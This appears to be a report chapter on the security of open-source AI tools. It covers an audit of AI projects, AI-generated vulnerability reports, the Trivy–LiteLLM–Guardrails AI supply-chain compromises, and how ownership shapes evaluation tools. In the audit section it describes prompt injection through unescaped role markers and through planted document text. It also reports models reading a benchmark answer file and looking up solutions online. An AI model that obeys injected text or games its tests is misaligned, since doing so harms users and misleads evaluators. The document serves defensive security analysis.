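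People cite this case both for and against Linus's Law. Open code helped Freund find the cause of the delay, and an outsider with no special access could warn everyone. But nobody had found the backdoor by reading the code, and a slightly faster one might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Collin had the best chance of catching it in review, and he had shared control because the work was too much for one person.

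### An audit of 25 AI projects

In late 2024, Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds security work, paid for an audit of 25 widely used open-source AI projects. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, carried it out without arranging anything with the maintainers beforehand. The projects included AutoGPT, LangChain, Ollama and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Each had between about 2,000 and 172,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

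The auditors looked at how each project handled changes, dependencies and reports of flaws, then spent four hours reading its code. They wanted every change to have approval from two maintainers who had not written any of it. None of the 25 projects met this standard consistently, and many merged some changes with no review. PickleScan appears to have only one maintainer, and a project with one maintainer cannot meet the standard.

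Other basic precautions were also rare. Nineteen projects ran no security-focused static analysis, in which a program searches source code for known kinds of mistake, and only one ran it on every change. Sixteen had no security policy telling outsiders how to report a flaw. Twenty used packages with known vulnerabilities, and five of those projects used 100 or more, though in a few cases most were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy. The auditors found no project that checked signatures, checksums or provenance for the data it downloaded.

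Auditors found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI after spending only four hours on each project. One application sent users' messages and the developer's instructions to the model as a single string, with markers to show where each began and ended. It did not remove those markers from what users typed, so an attacker could write a message that the model would treat as the developer's instruction. Another application answered questions about uploaded documents. The auditors planted text in one document, which made the application give harmful health advice and leave out the contents of other documents.

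The auditors also added fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of odd input to try to make it crash, to one project. This uncovered nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security.

Twelve projects had no published vulnerabilities from the previous two years. The auditors found no trace of earlier security work on any of them, so it is more likely that nobody had looked for vulnerabilities than that the code had none.

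Korczynski and Korczynski listed the projects but did not say which findings applied to each. They reported the vulnerabilities privately to each team. This protects users while a flaw remains open, but a company that depends on, say, LangChain cannot learn from the audit whether any of the ten vulnerabilities affected LangChain. The company can check some of the other findings itself, since security policies and approvals are visible on GitHub.

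None of the 25 projects was a red-teaming scanner, a guardrail or a model-file scanner. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) covers code closer to these tools, from 27 public repositories for testing the safety of language models. It found substantial room for improvement in code quality, and some repositories displayed successful jailbreak replies without warning. These two studies give no reason to assume that security tools are better than other AI projects, though they might be, because their developers routinely think about attacks.

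### More reports than maintainers can read

The audit describes projects that few people had checked. Since then, AI has made code easy to check, and maintainers of important software now receive more reports than they can handle.

At first, many of the AI-written bug reports were worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received so many that in January 2026 he ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) dates the improvement to that spring, when AI companies gave selected researchers access to much stronger models. By April, Stenberg was saying that the bad reports had stopped and that curl was receiving more and more very good ones, almost all made with the help of AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

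Good reports also take time to review. OpenSSL, whose encryption code protects much of the internet, used to get around nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026, it was getting about 70. A maintainer of the image library ImageMagick estimates that reading and understanding one security report takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, nine messages would take up to nine hours a month and 70 would take 35 to 70 hours, not including time spent on fixes.

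The increase reaches well beyond a few famous projects. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports that 88,601 vulnerabilities were published in 2026 by 29 October, more than double the number at the same point in 2025, and that mostly unpaid volunteers deal with those in open-source projects. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, reports that researchers are also using private vulnerability reports on GitHub at record scale.

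Many reports describe flaws that someone else has already found. In May, Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers had used the same AI tools and reported the same vulnerabilities. This duplication weakens the comparison between AI tools and Raymond's many eyeballs, since twenty people who run the same model on the same code are closer to one reader than to twenty. Their reports may still be urgent, because an attacker with the same model can find the flaw too.

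Maintainers also have more proposed changes to read. The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers for a study sponsored by Red Hat. The foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers were getting more contributions than before generative AI. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality "AI slop", or 31% in large projects. These figures are impressions rather than counts, and a tired reviewer may blame AI for bad code that a person wrote. About a quarter of maintainers had no check in place for AI-assisted code, and about one contributor in five never disclosed using AI.

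### From thousands of findings to 14 released fixes

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried checking AI findings before they reached maintainers. According to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

A Microsoft model scanned the code first, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it, spending about two days on each project. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws by 15 November 2026. Of those fixes, 14 had reached an official release.

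If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most one in twenty raw findings became a report. Duplicates account for an unknown share of the rest, so this ratio doesn't measure the model's precision, but it gives an idea of how much maintainers would have had to sort through without the checking. Even with the checking, only one flaw in seven had a fix in an official release by mid-November. Some of the reports may have been recent, so the share has probably risen since. A Netty maintainer told the organisers that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

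Over six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by October 2026, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new service, OSS Scanner, skips that review and sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who sign up for free periodic scans. Each report explains the suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it.

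Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical, in 48 projects. Eighty-five met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). This precision is far better than that of most of the guardrails and model-file scanners in earlier sections. With only 97 findings, though, the true share of wrong ones could be as high as about 5.6%, and the figures come from the company that makes the scanner. They also exclude less serious findings and don't measure how many flaws the scanner missed. Anthropic warns that reports may exaggerate a flaw's severity or be wrong about what a project is supposed to protect against.

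### Can AI review replace human reviewers?

AI can already do much of the work of finding ordinary mistakes in existing code. Models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. Few volunteers have time to search the same code for flaws repeatedly, while OSS Scanner repeats its scans periodically for free. An AI review of the 25 audited projects today would very probably find more flaws than two auditors could in four hours per project.

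A scan of the XZ Utils repository would have covered the backdoor's disguised test files but not the script that activated them, which was only in the release archive. An AI reviewer might have caught the script by comparing the archive with the repository. But somebody would have had to request that comparison and act on the result, and by then one of the two people able to do so was the attacker.

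Someone also has to confirm each finding. Microsoft's researchers did this in the pilot, while OSS Scanner leaves it to the maintainer. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL says an engineer can verify a flaw straight away if the report includes a working exploit, and he rates Anthropic's reports, including unedited model output, as equal to and sometimes better than those from people. Exploits help less when the question is whether the behaviour is a flaw at all. For instance, PickleScan's maintainer has to decide whether an unlisted function is dangerous enough to forbid, which depends on how many harmless models use it.

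AI can draft the fix as well. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. The companies that sell such tools still leave the decision to a person. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a separate product, suggests patches but sends nothing out until the user approves it. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes the scanner behind the pilot as extending human security teams' reach, not replacing them.

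Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey now also use AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. This saves time, but a maintainer who approves AI-written patches based on AI-written summaries will gradually know less about the code. The project's truck factor could then effectively fall to zero, even though the change history still lists an author for every file.

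The projects with the fewest people may also benefit least from free scans. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for established, critical projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and brand-new projects do not usually qualify. A young guardrail project with one unpaid maintainer would probably be too new and too short-staffed to qualify. If it were accepted, that maintainer would receive all the reports.

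## Can a security tool itself become the way in for attackers?

Most of the AI projects that Korczynski and Korczynski audited did not scan their own code for security flaws. Adding a scanner would fix that, but it would also add third-party code that often runs unattended on a machine that holds passwords. In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy, a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Five days later, they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used AI package, apparently using a key stolen through Trivy. In May, a malicious version of Guardrails AI appeared on PyPI.

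### Keys within reach

Many projects run their security tools in a pipeline, a series of automatic steps that GitHub or a similar service runs when somebody changes the code. The same pipeline often publishes releases, so it may hold a publishing key, which works like a password for the project's PyPI account. A program that runs in one step can sometimes read keys meant for another. The AI software company Comet reports in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* that it found API keys in its own pipelines that every step could read, including the step that installs packages.

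People also have a good reason to run the newest version of a security tool, since an old one misses new attacks. But if they update right away, a malicious release can reach many machines before anyone has examined it.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The chain began in late February 2026, when a group called TeamPCP exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's pipeline and took a powerful access token, according to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*. Trivy's developers disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced credentials, but on 19 March attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4.

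They also changed the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines. Its versions have tags, labels that point to a particular state of the code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so projects that specified an old version by its tag got the malware too. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how this code searched the pipeline's memory and files for credentials. The code sent them to a web address that imitated the name of Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, with two letters swapped.

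By 20 March, the attackers were using what they had stolen. They released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, on npm, the JavaScript package index. The worm republished dozens of packages with malicious code added. On 23 March, the attackers reached pipeline components made by Checkmarx, another security company.

LiteLLM followed on 24 March. It is a gateway that passes requests from applications to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, so it holds keys for all of them. Its pipeline used Trivy for security scans and installed the newest version each time, according to *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026). In *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's developers say they believe the breach originated with Trivy. After the breach, somebody uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline.

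Both versions contained the same malware, which collected cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines. In 1.82.7, it ran only when a program used LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran the malware whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

Malicious versions of Telnyx, a telephone-services package, appeared on 27 March. In *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, Krebs (2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes the pattern as a cycle in which malware in one developer tool steals credentials from people who write other tools, which the attackers then use to infect those tools. In August, Australian police announced 14 charges against two men accused of belonging to TeamPCP, according to Vicens (2026) in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source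 software hacking*.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Callum McMahon, of the AI company FutureSearch, used a code editor plugin that depended on LiteLLM. The installer automatically fetched the newest version without McMahon requesting it, as FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains. The download came six minutes after the upload of version 1.82.8. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, until about 11,000 processes froze the laptop. McMahon forced a restart 17 minutes after the upload, according to FutureSearch's published timeline. With help from Anthropic's Claude, McMahon then confirmed that the package was malicious and reported it to PyPI. Willison (2026) describes the exchange in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*.

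The runaway processes were caused by a bug in the malware, so luck clearly helped expose the attack. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway, suggests in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that the attack could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks without the bug. The Telnyx case suggests a shorter delay, because PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes even though nobody has described a similar bug there. But researchers were already looking for TeamPCP's work by then.

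According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, someone first reported the malicious LiteLLM versions 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and PyPI quarantined them, blocking downloads, 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. By then, users and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs were taking whatever version was newest. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of the roughly 258,000 installs LiteLLM would normally have in that time, at about 1,700 a minute. The number of victims is probably much smaller than the number of downloads, because one pipeline may download the same package many times a day.

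LiteLLM estimates that the exposure lasted only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figures rule this out, since the first report had not arrived by then. A company that checked its installation records for only those 40 minutes could miss an infection. LiteLLM's instructions to users are safer, because they cover every install from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC. According to Dholakia and Jaff in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00.

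### The Guardrails AI compromise

Seven weeks later, the same malware campaign reached Guardrails AI. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker published version 0.10.1 on PyPI. The security company Gurucul reports that, according to the project, someone stole a Guardrails AI employee's GitHub access token and used it to start workflows in several Guardrails AI repositories.

In OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), Google's open-source security team attributed the malware in the guardrails-ai package to a TeamPCP worm. The worm stole credentials and then tried to add itself to every package the victim could publish. The same wave of attacks hit more than 170 npm packages, according to a summary by LiteLLM, which was not affected this time.

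Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The developers' advisory, published as OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), told users to go back to version 0.10.0 and to install it from GitHub during the quarantine. Anyone who had installed 0.10.1 had to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach, and check their GitHub accounts for workflows and repositories they had not created. On 13 May, Guardrails AI cancelled all API keys for its hosted services. According to NIST, the later version 0.10.2 is also safe.

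Two statements in the advisory could falsely reassure users. It says the affected users are those who installed the package "on May 11", but 6 p.m. in California was already 12 May in Europe and Asia. It also reports no evidence that user data left through the company's own systems, but OSV's record links the malware to four outside web domains, so stolen data probably never passed through the company's systems.

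### Five defences against four attacks

A later attack on LiteLLM is a harder test of the usual defences. On 21 October 2026, attackers published malicious version 1.107.0 through LiteLLM's own pipeline rather than bypassing it. The table shows rough judgements of whether each defence would have worked.

| Defence | Trivy to LiteLLM's key, March | LiteLLM to its users, March | Guardrails AI to its users, May | LiteLLM to its users, October |
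|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version with checksum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day wait | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Yes, unless the thief used them at once | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Signed build record | No | Only if users expected one | Unclear | No |
| Tool runs without secrets | Yes | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |

### Fixed versions with checksums

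A project can pin every package it installs, which means naming the exact version. It should also store each file's checksum, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, so that the installer rejects a different file with the same name and version. Tools such as `uv lock` record both in a lock file, including for packages that are installed because other packages need them, which is how LiteLLM reached McMahon's laptop. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` is not a substitute because it records versions without checksums.

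Pinning protected the users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software and everything it needs. But Willison cites a count by Daniel Hnyk, who found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not pin it in a way that would have kept the malware out.

A version name without a checksum is weaker because attackers can point the name at different code, as they did with Trivy's tags. Comet recommends identifying pipeline components by commit hash, a fingerprint of the code that attackers cannot reassign. On PyPI, anyone who stole a publishing key could similarly add a new file to an old, trusted release. In July 2026, PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old.

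Checksums would not have protected a project that created its lock file during the attack, because the lock file would have listed the malware's checksum as the correct one.

### Waiting before an update

An installer with a three-day waiting period ignores anything uploaded in the last 72 hours. Python's standard installer, pip, has offered this setting since version 26.1 in April 2026. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July, according to Willison. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Guardrails AI were all discovered within hours, so a three-day wait would have kept them out. However, a setting in pip would not have covered Trivy, which projects install in other ways.

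The main objection to waiting is that it also delays security fixes. A published fix can increase the danger for those who wait, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. For this reason, LiteLLM sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry before making them public.

PyPI accepts the objection and recommends combining the wait with a vulnerability scanner that identifies urgent fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, skip the wait for security updates by default, and users can override it for a single install. This answers most of the objection, but only if somebody has labelled the release as a security fix. A new guardrail version that recognises a new kind of attack may not have that label, so its users would wait the full three days. For most organisations, that seems a minor inconvenience compared with replacing every credential on a machine.

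Even if everyone waited, and there were no early victims like McMahon to raise the alarm, malware could still be caught. Researchers scan new uploads, and reports from people PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. Malware that goes unnoticed for longer than a few days' wait is a bigger problem. The backdoor in XZ Utils went undetected for at least four weeks.

### Short-lived credentials and signed build records

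An ordinary PyPI publishing key works until somebody cancels it, so a thief can use it long after stealing it. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (September 2025) reported that attackers had altered workflows in many repositories to send out stored publishing keys. The attackers obtained some keys but do not appear to have used them before PyPI cancelled them.

Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, a project can publish without a stored key. The maintainer registers a workflow with PyPI, and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived credential each time it runs. If LiteLLM had relied on this scheme alone in March, the attackers would have had no lasting key to steal from its pipeline.

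The scheme also supports attestations, which are signed records linking a file on PyPI to the repository, workflow and exact state of the code used to build it. A file uploaded with a stolen key would lack the usual record, which could alert users who check. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the March attack, so nobody had reason to find a missing record suspicious at the time.

In October, the attackers took control of the pipeline that PyPI trusted, so *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* overstates the protection Trusted Publishers offers when it says it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". Wang (2026) traces the takeover to May in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. That month, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The team removed the file and noted that the key needed cancelling, but never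 cancelled it.

On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave control over all the project's repositories. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, used the owner's token to remove restrictions, and pointed the release workflow at a malicious repository. Publishing normally required approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to allow more frequent releases, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other.

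LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. Trivy's malicious release also came through the project's normal release system. The build record for such a release can be genuine, but it doesn't show whether the code is harmful, however high its build-security level. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded LiteLLM 1.107.0 about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run.

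Short-lived credentials are still worth having because they block a common method of attack. Willison reports that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda collected 18 compromises of open-source projects from 2024 and 2025 and attributed about five to stolen long-lived credentials. Another five began with phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their login details.

### Keeping secrets away from the tool

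A vulnerability scanner needs to read a project's code but not publish it. If Trivy had run where it could not reach LiteLLM's publishing key, the malware in Trivy could not have stolen it. Comet recommends giving each secret only to the step that needs it. This may not be enough against malware like that in Trivy, which read the memory of the program running the pipeline. Running the scanner on a separate machine that never receives the publishing key is safer. After March, LiteLLM added isolated environments to its release process, but these did not prevent the October attack.

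Users can isolate some AI security tools more than others. A model-file scanner can inspect a downloaded folder on a machine with no passwords and no internet connection. A red-teaming scanner such as garak needs a key if it tests a model over the internet, but the tester can create one just for the test and set a spending limit. A guardrail reads live conversations and a gateway needs the keys to its models, so an attacker who took over either tool could steal that data, and isolation can only reduce what else they could steal.

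### Clean source, malicious package

The malware in LiteLLM on 24 March was only in the packages on PyPI. Someone who read all of the project's public code would not have found it, and people who installed LiteLLM from GitHub were safe. A careful review of a project's source therefore does not show that the package users install is safe.

Users can close this gap by unpacking the download and comparing it with the source for the same version, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends. LiteLLM did this for 20 earlier PyPI releases after the March attack, and all of them matched. In March, even a quick check of GitHub would have raised suspicion, because FutureSearch found no release there matching version 1.82.8. Comparing the October package with the public code would probably have exposed it too, since the attacker had built it from a different repository.

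Google's OSS Rebuild project automatically rebuilds popular packages from source and compares the results with the published files. In July 2025, Willison counted 5,028 PyPI packages in its records. A match shows that the package came from the public code, so a reviewer's findings about that code also apply to the package. But the files will also match if an attacker has slipped malware past the reviewers and into the source.

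## What changes when companies contribute to, run or buy a project?

A company can lawfully gain the power to publish a project's releases by hiring its maintainers or buying the firm that employs them. Attackers stole this power to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM and Guardrails AI. The results of company acquisitions so far are mixed. LLM Guard had no further releases after Palo Alto Networks bought its owner, but Promptfoo still had the same open licence in August 2026, after OpenAI bought it earlier that year. Sharing a project among several organisations brings other problems. Inspect Evals, a joint library of AI tests, grew until its maintainers could no longer check every new test thoroughly.

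### Six levers of control

Merge rights determine which changes enter the code, and release keys determine which files users install. Four other levers are easier to overlook.

A project's roadmap is the plan for what its developers will build and fix next. Whoever pays the developers has most of the influence over the roadmap, regardless of the project's rules.

A project's name includes its trademark, its repository address and its package name on PyPI. Anyone may copy LLM Guard's code, but the usual install command installs whatever the holder of the package name on PyPI has published.

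A project's owner can often release the next version under a different licence, but cannot withdraw the existing licence from copies already released. Most tools in this field use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which let any company build the code into a closed product.

A contributor agreement is a contract that gives the project's owner rights over other people's changes, often including the right to release them under a new licence. Every first-time contributor to the LM Evaluation Harness, an open tool for running benchmarks on language models, is asked to accept one. Such agreements matter most under licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source. Under the MIT licence, the owner can use a volunteer's work in a paid product even without an agreement.

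Foundations differ in their rules, so the last column shows a common arrangement rather than a universal one.

| Lever | Under a single company | Under a foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rights | Employees chosen by the company | Maintainers from several employers, under written rules |
| Release keys | The company's accounts | The foundation's accounts, or maintainers it recognises |
| Roadmap | The company's managers | A technical committee, but employers decide what their staff work on |
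| Name | The company | The foundation |
| Licence of future versions | The company, within the limits of other people's copyright | Fixed in the project's charter |
| Contributor agreement | Gives rights to the company | Gives rights to the foundation, or there is none |

A foundation mainly stops one member from walking off with the name and the accounts. It cannot make a member keep paying its engineers.

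### How Inspect Evals checked a new test

A non-profit, Generality Labs, maintains Inspect Evals in a repository that belongs to a UK government account, so the project fits neither the volunteer nor the company category. The UK AI Security Institute started it because organisations were each writing their own versions of the same tests, without outside review.

Volunteers did much of the early work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that then maintained the library, organised this work. Groups of five to ten engineers spent five weeks turning published tests into code that runs on Inspect. Each contributor first wrote a plan covering the test's scope, method and scoring, and a project manager and another volunteer reviewed it. Volunteers then checked one another's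 code in pairs. Maintainers read logs to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks, since a broken tool would make every model look incapable.

The new version also had to reproduce the original's results to within 5%. It often failed at first because settings such as the model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary, were unpublished. Contributors who could not afford a full run used a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data. Small samples make a 5% margin hard to interpret. If a model's true score is 80% and the sample has 100 questions, chance alone will put the result more than five percentage points off about one time in six.

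Matching the original also copies its mistakes, so a faithful copy of a faulty safety test would pass the 5% check. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major issues in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, compared with 13.2% of mathematics tasks. The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, though an automated auditor can also be wrong.

By early 2026, Inspect Evals required more than matching scores. Under its *Evaluation Checklist*, contributors had to supply a validity report on whether the test's name, data and scoring fitted what it claimed to measure. They also had to analyse the transcripts from each model tested, or a random 100 if there were more. AI agents could do much of this, but a human maintainer reviewed the code before merging it.

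### Why it stopped taking new tests

The Inspect Evals library now holds more than 120 evaluations, up from about 70 in mid-2025. On 8 May 2026 it stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons for the change. Evaluations in one package share its dependencies, so pinning versions for one evaluation can break another. Thorough checks on every submission also caused "unreasonable amounts of friction".

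| | Test stored in Inspect Evals | Test listed in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Code | In the shared repository | In the author's repository, at a fixed version |
| Check of the code | AI tools, then a human maintainer | Automated checks and a review by Anthropic's Claude |
| Validity report and transcripts | Required by the checklist | Optional |
| Repairs | Generality Labs and approved contributors | The author |

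According to the Inspect Evals guide to the register, Claude checks that a new listing's test has data and a scorer, that the description matches the code, and that the code does not steal credentials or mine cryptocurrency. These checks do not establish that the scorer gives the right verdict. A maintainer can override any of Claude's objections, including those about security. Inspect Evals plans to show quality ratings beside each listing and let users decide how much they matter.

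If an author leaves, users can still run the listed code, because the listing points to one exact version of it. But the register doesn't make anyone responsible for repairing that code. If the licence allows it, someone else could fix a copy and ask for the listing to point to that copy instead.

Repairing a test can also change its scores. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, which tests whether models can do machine-learning work. In February 2026, a new version raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes, so a model tested afterwards might score higher than an older one only because it had more time. Every test in Inspect Evals therefore has a version number that goes up when a change could affect results, and users who want a fair comparison have to run both models on the same version.

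### Errors and money

In September 2025, six staff of the UK AI Security Institute and two of its American counterpart, CAISI, gave detailed feedback on Inspect Evals. They said some tests had crashed and others had failed silently, because a tool was badly configured or a model had cheated unnoticed. Users who did not trust the code ran their own checks, duplicating work the shared library was meant to save. Arcadia Impact reported these complaints in an appeal for funds, before Generality Labs took over as maintainer. Arcadia had reason to emphasize problems that money would solve, but also to avoid making the product look unreliable.

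One known error may have come from the library. CAISI found that the answer to a task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was in a configuration file where the tested models could read it, and some did. An engineer at the UK institute says CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, but CAISI does not say whether that version already contained the answer or the answer got there later. CAISI found the problem by searching transcripts, which is also how it caught GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 looking up Cybench solutions online.

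The appeal also shows how much shared code can depend on one funder. Arcadia Impact had asked the UK institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but got enough for 1.2. It calculated that this would cover about two-thirds of the engineering hours needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on time, and warned that most reviews and bug fixes might stop without more money. Private donors then filled the $50,000 gap. The original funder was a government with a strong interest in the tests, so projects that rely on governments, not just companies, risk losing support.

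### LLM Guard and ModelScan after the sale

LLM Guard has changed hands twice. Its first owner was a small company, Laiyer AI, which Protect AI (2024) bought in January 2024. Protect AI called the tool "freely available today" and in the same announcement promised a commercial version with more features. Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025. Three months later it released Prisma AIRS 2.0, a paid security platform, and said the release completed the integration of Protect AI's technology.

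Paying customers therefore got a product, while the free tool, LLM Guard, had its last release in May 2025, two months before the sale closed. Work may have slowed because of the coming sale or for an unrelated reason, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. A copy of Protect AI's GitHub page from about March 2026 shows that LLM Guard's repository last changed on 15 December 2025 and had 16 proposed changes still waiting. The owners archived the repository in July. Ben calls this the familiar course for open-source tools backed by venture capital, although Ben's employer sells a replacement.

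ModelScan was part of the same purchase and has been somewhat more active than LLM Guard. Its repository had a change on 18 February 2026, seven months after the sale, though this doesn't show that a new version was released. The project kept its Apache 2.0 licence and had 36 open issues and 13 proposed changes waiting.

LLM Guard's MIT licence lets anyone continue the work, and outsiders have published a copy under another name. PyPI's *llm guardrails maintained* promises timely security updates, bug fixes and new features. To switch, users have to find the copy, change their code and decide whether to trust a new publisher with a package that reads their users' messages. The licence doesn't ensure that anyone will take over the project or that whoever does will be competent.

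### Promptfoo under OpenAI

Promptfoo makes a red-teaming scanner and ModelAudit, the model-file scanner with the doubtful claim of "zero false positives". In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents at work. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would stay open source and that they would continue to serve users and customers. Promptfoo had 130,000 developers active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies used it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* called the open-source promise "the line to watch".

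By August 2026 the promise about the licence had held. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains under the MIT licence, according to the project's introduction in a copy of the code made that month. The copy's history contains 8,699 changes, but that total doesn't show whether work sped up or slowed down after the sale. Under the promise, OpenAI could keep all existing code under MIT and still put new attacks into Frontier first, or only there.

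### When the owner's models are the ones under test

OpenAI now owns a scanner that its customers use to test OpenAI's models and those of its competitors, so it has an interest in good results for its own models. The scanner's developers could improve those results without falsifying anything. They could write fewer attacks of the kind that work on OpenAI's models, or hold back a new attack until OpenAI had fixed the weakness. Holding back the attack would be responsible security practice, but it would also improve the models' scores.

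Bias could also enter through the evaluator, even by accident. The HarmBench classifier that Wan and colleagues tested missed far more successful attacks on one Llama model than on another, though nobody had designed it to favour either. Developers who test an evaluator mostly on their own company's models will tend to fix the mistakes they see there, which could make it stricter or more lenient with those models than with a competitor's, depending on which mistakes they notice.

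Webster and D'Angelo respond to worries about the sale mainly by saying that the code will stay open. Open code helps guard against changes to existing attacks and evaluators, because anyone can compare the versions from before and after the sale or run both on the same models. It helps much less with omissions, because readers can't see an attack that nobody wrote or that OpenAI kept private. There seems to be no published comparison of Promptfoo's results before and after the sale, so there is no evidence of bias and little evidence against it.

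The arrangement also has advantages, because a developer knows its own models well and has strong reasons to find their weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic had the same conflict with Petri but gave the tool's development to Meridian Labs. Complete independence is hard in such a small field, though. In 2025, one of Inspect Evals' engineers was also doing contract work for Anthropic, and Claude now reviews the code of tests that other people will run on it.

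### Three joint bodies

Several companies have also tried to share the work. Poireault counts at least five new initiatives to secure open-source software during about two months of 2026. Two of them and an older coalition are somewhat relevant to AI security tools.

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 25 June, focuses on fixing flaws. Its founders include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, as well as banks and telecoms companies. Organisations join by contributing engineers or money. A shared response team is meant to collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates and develop fixes with each project. Maintainers keep their merge rights because fixes go back to the original project on their terms.

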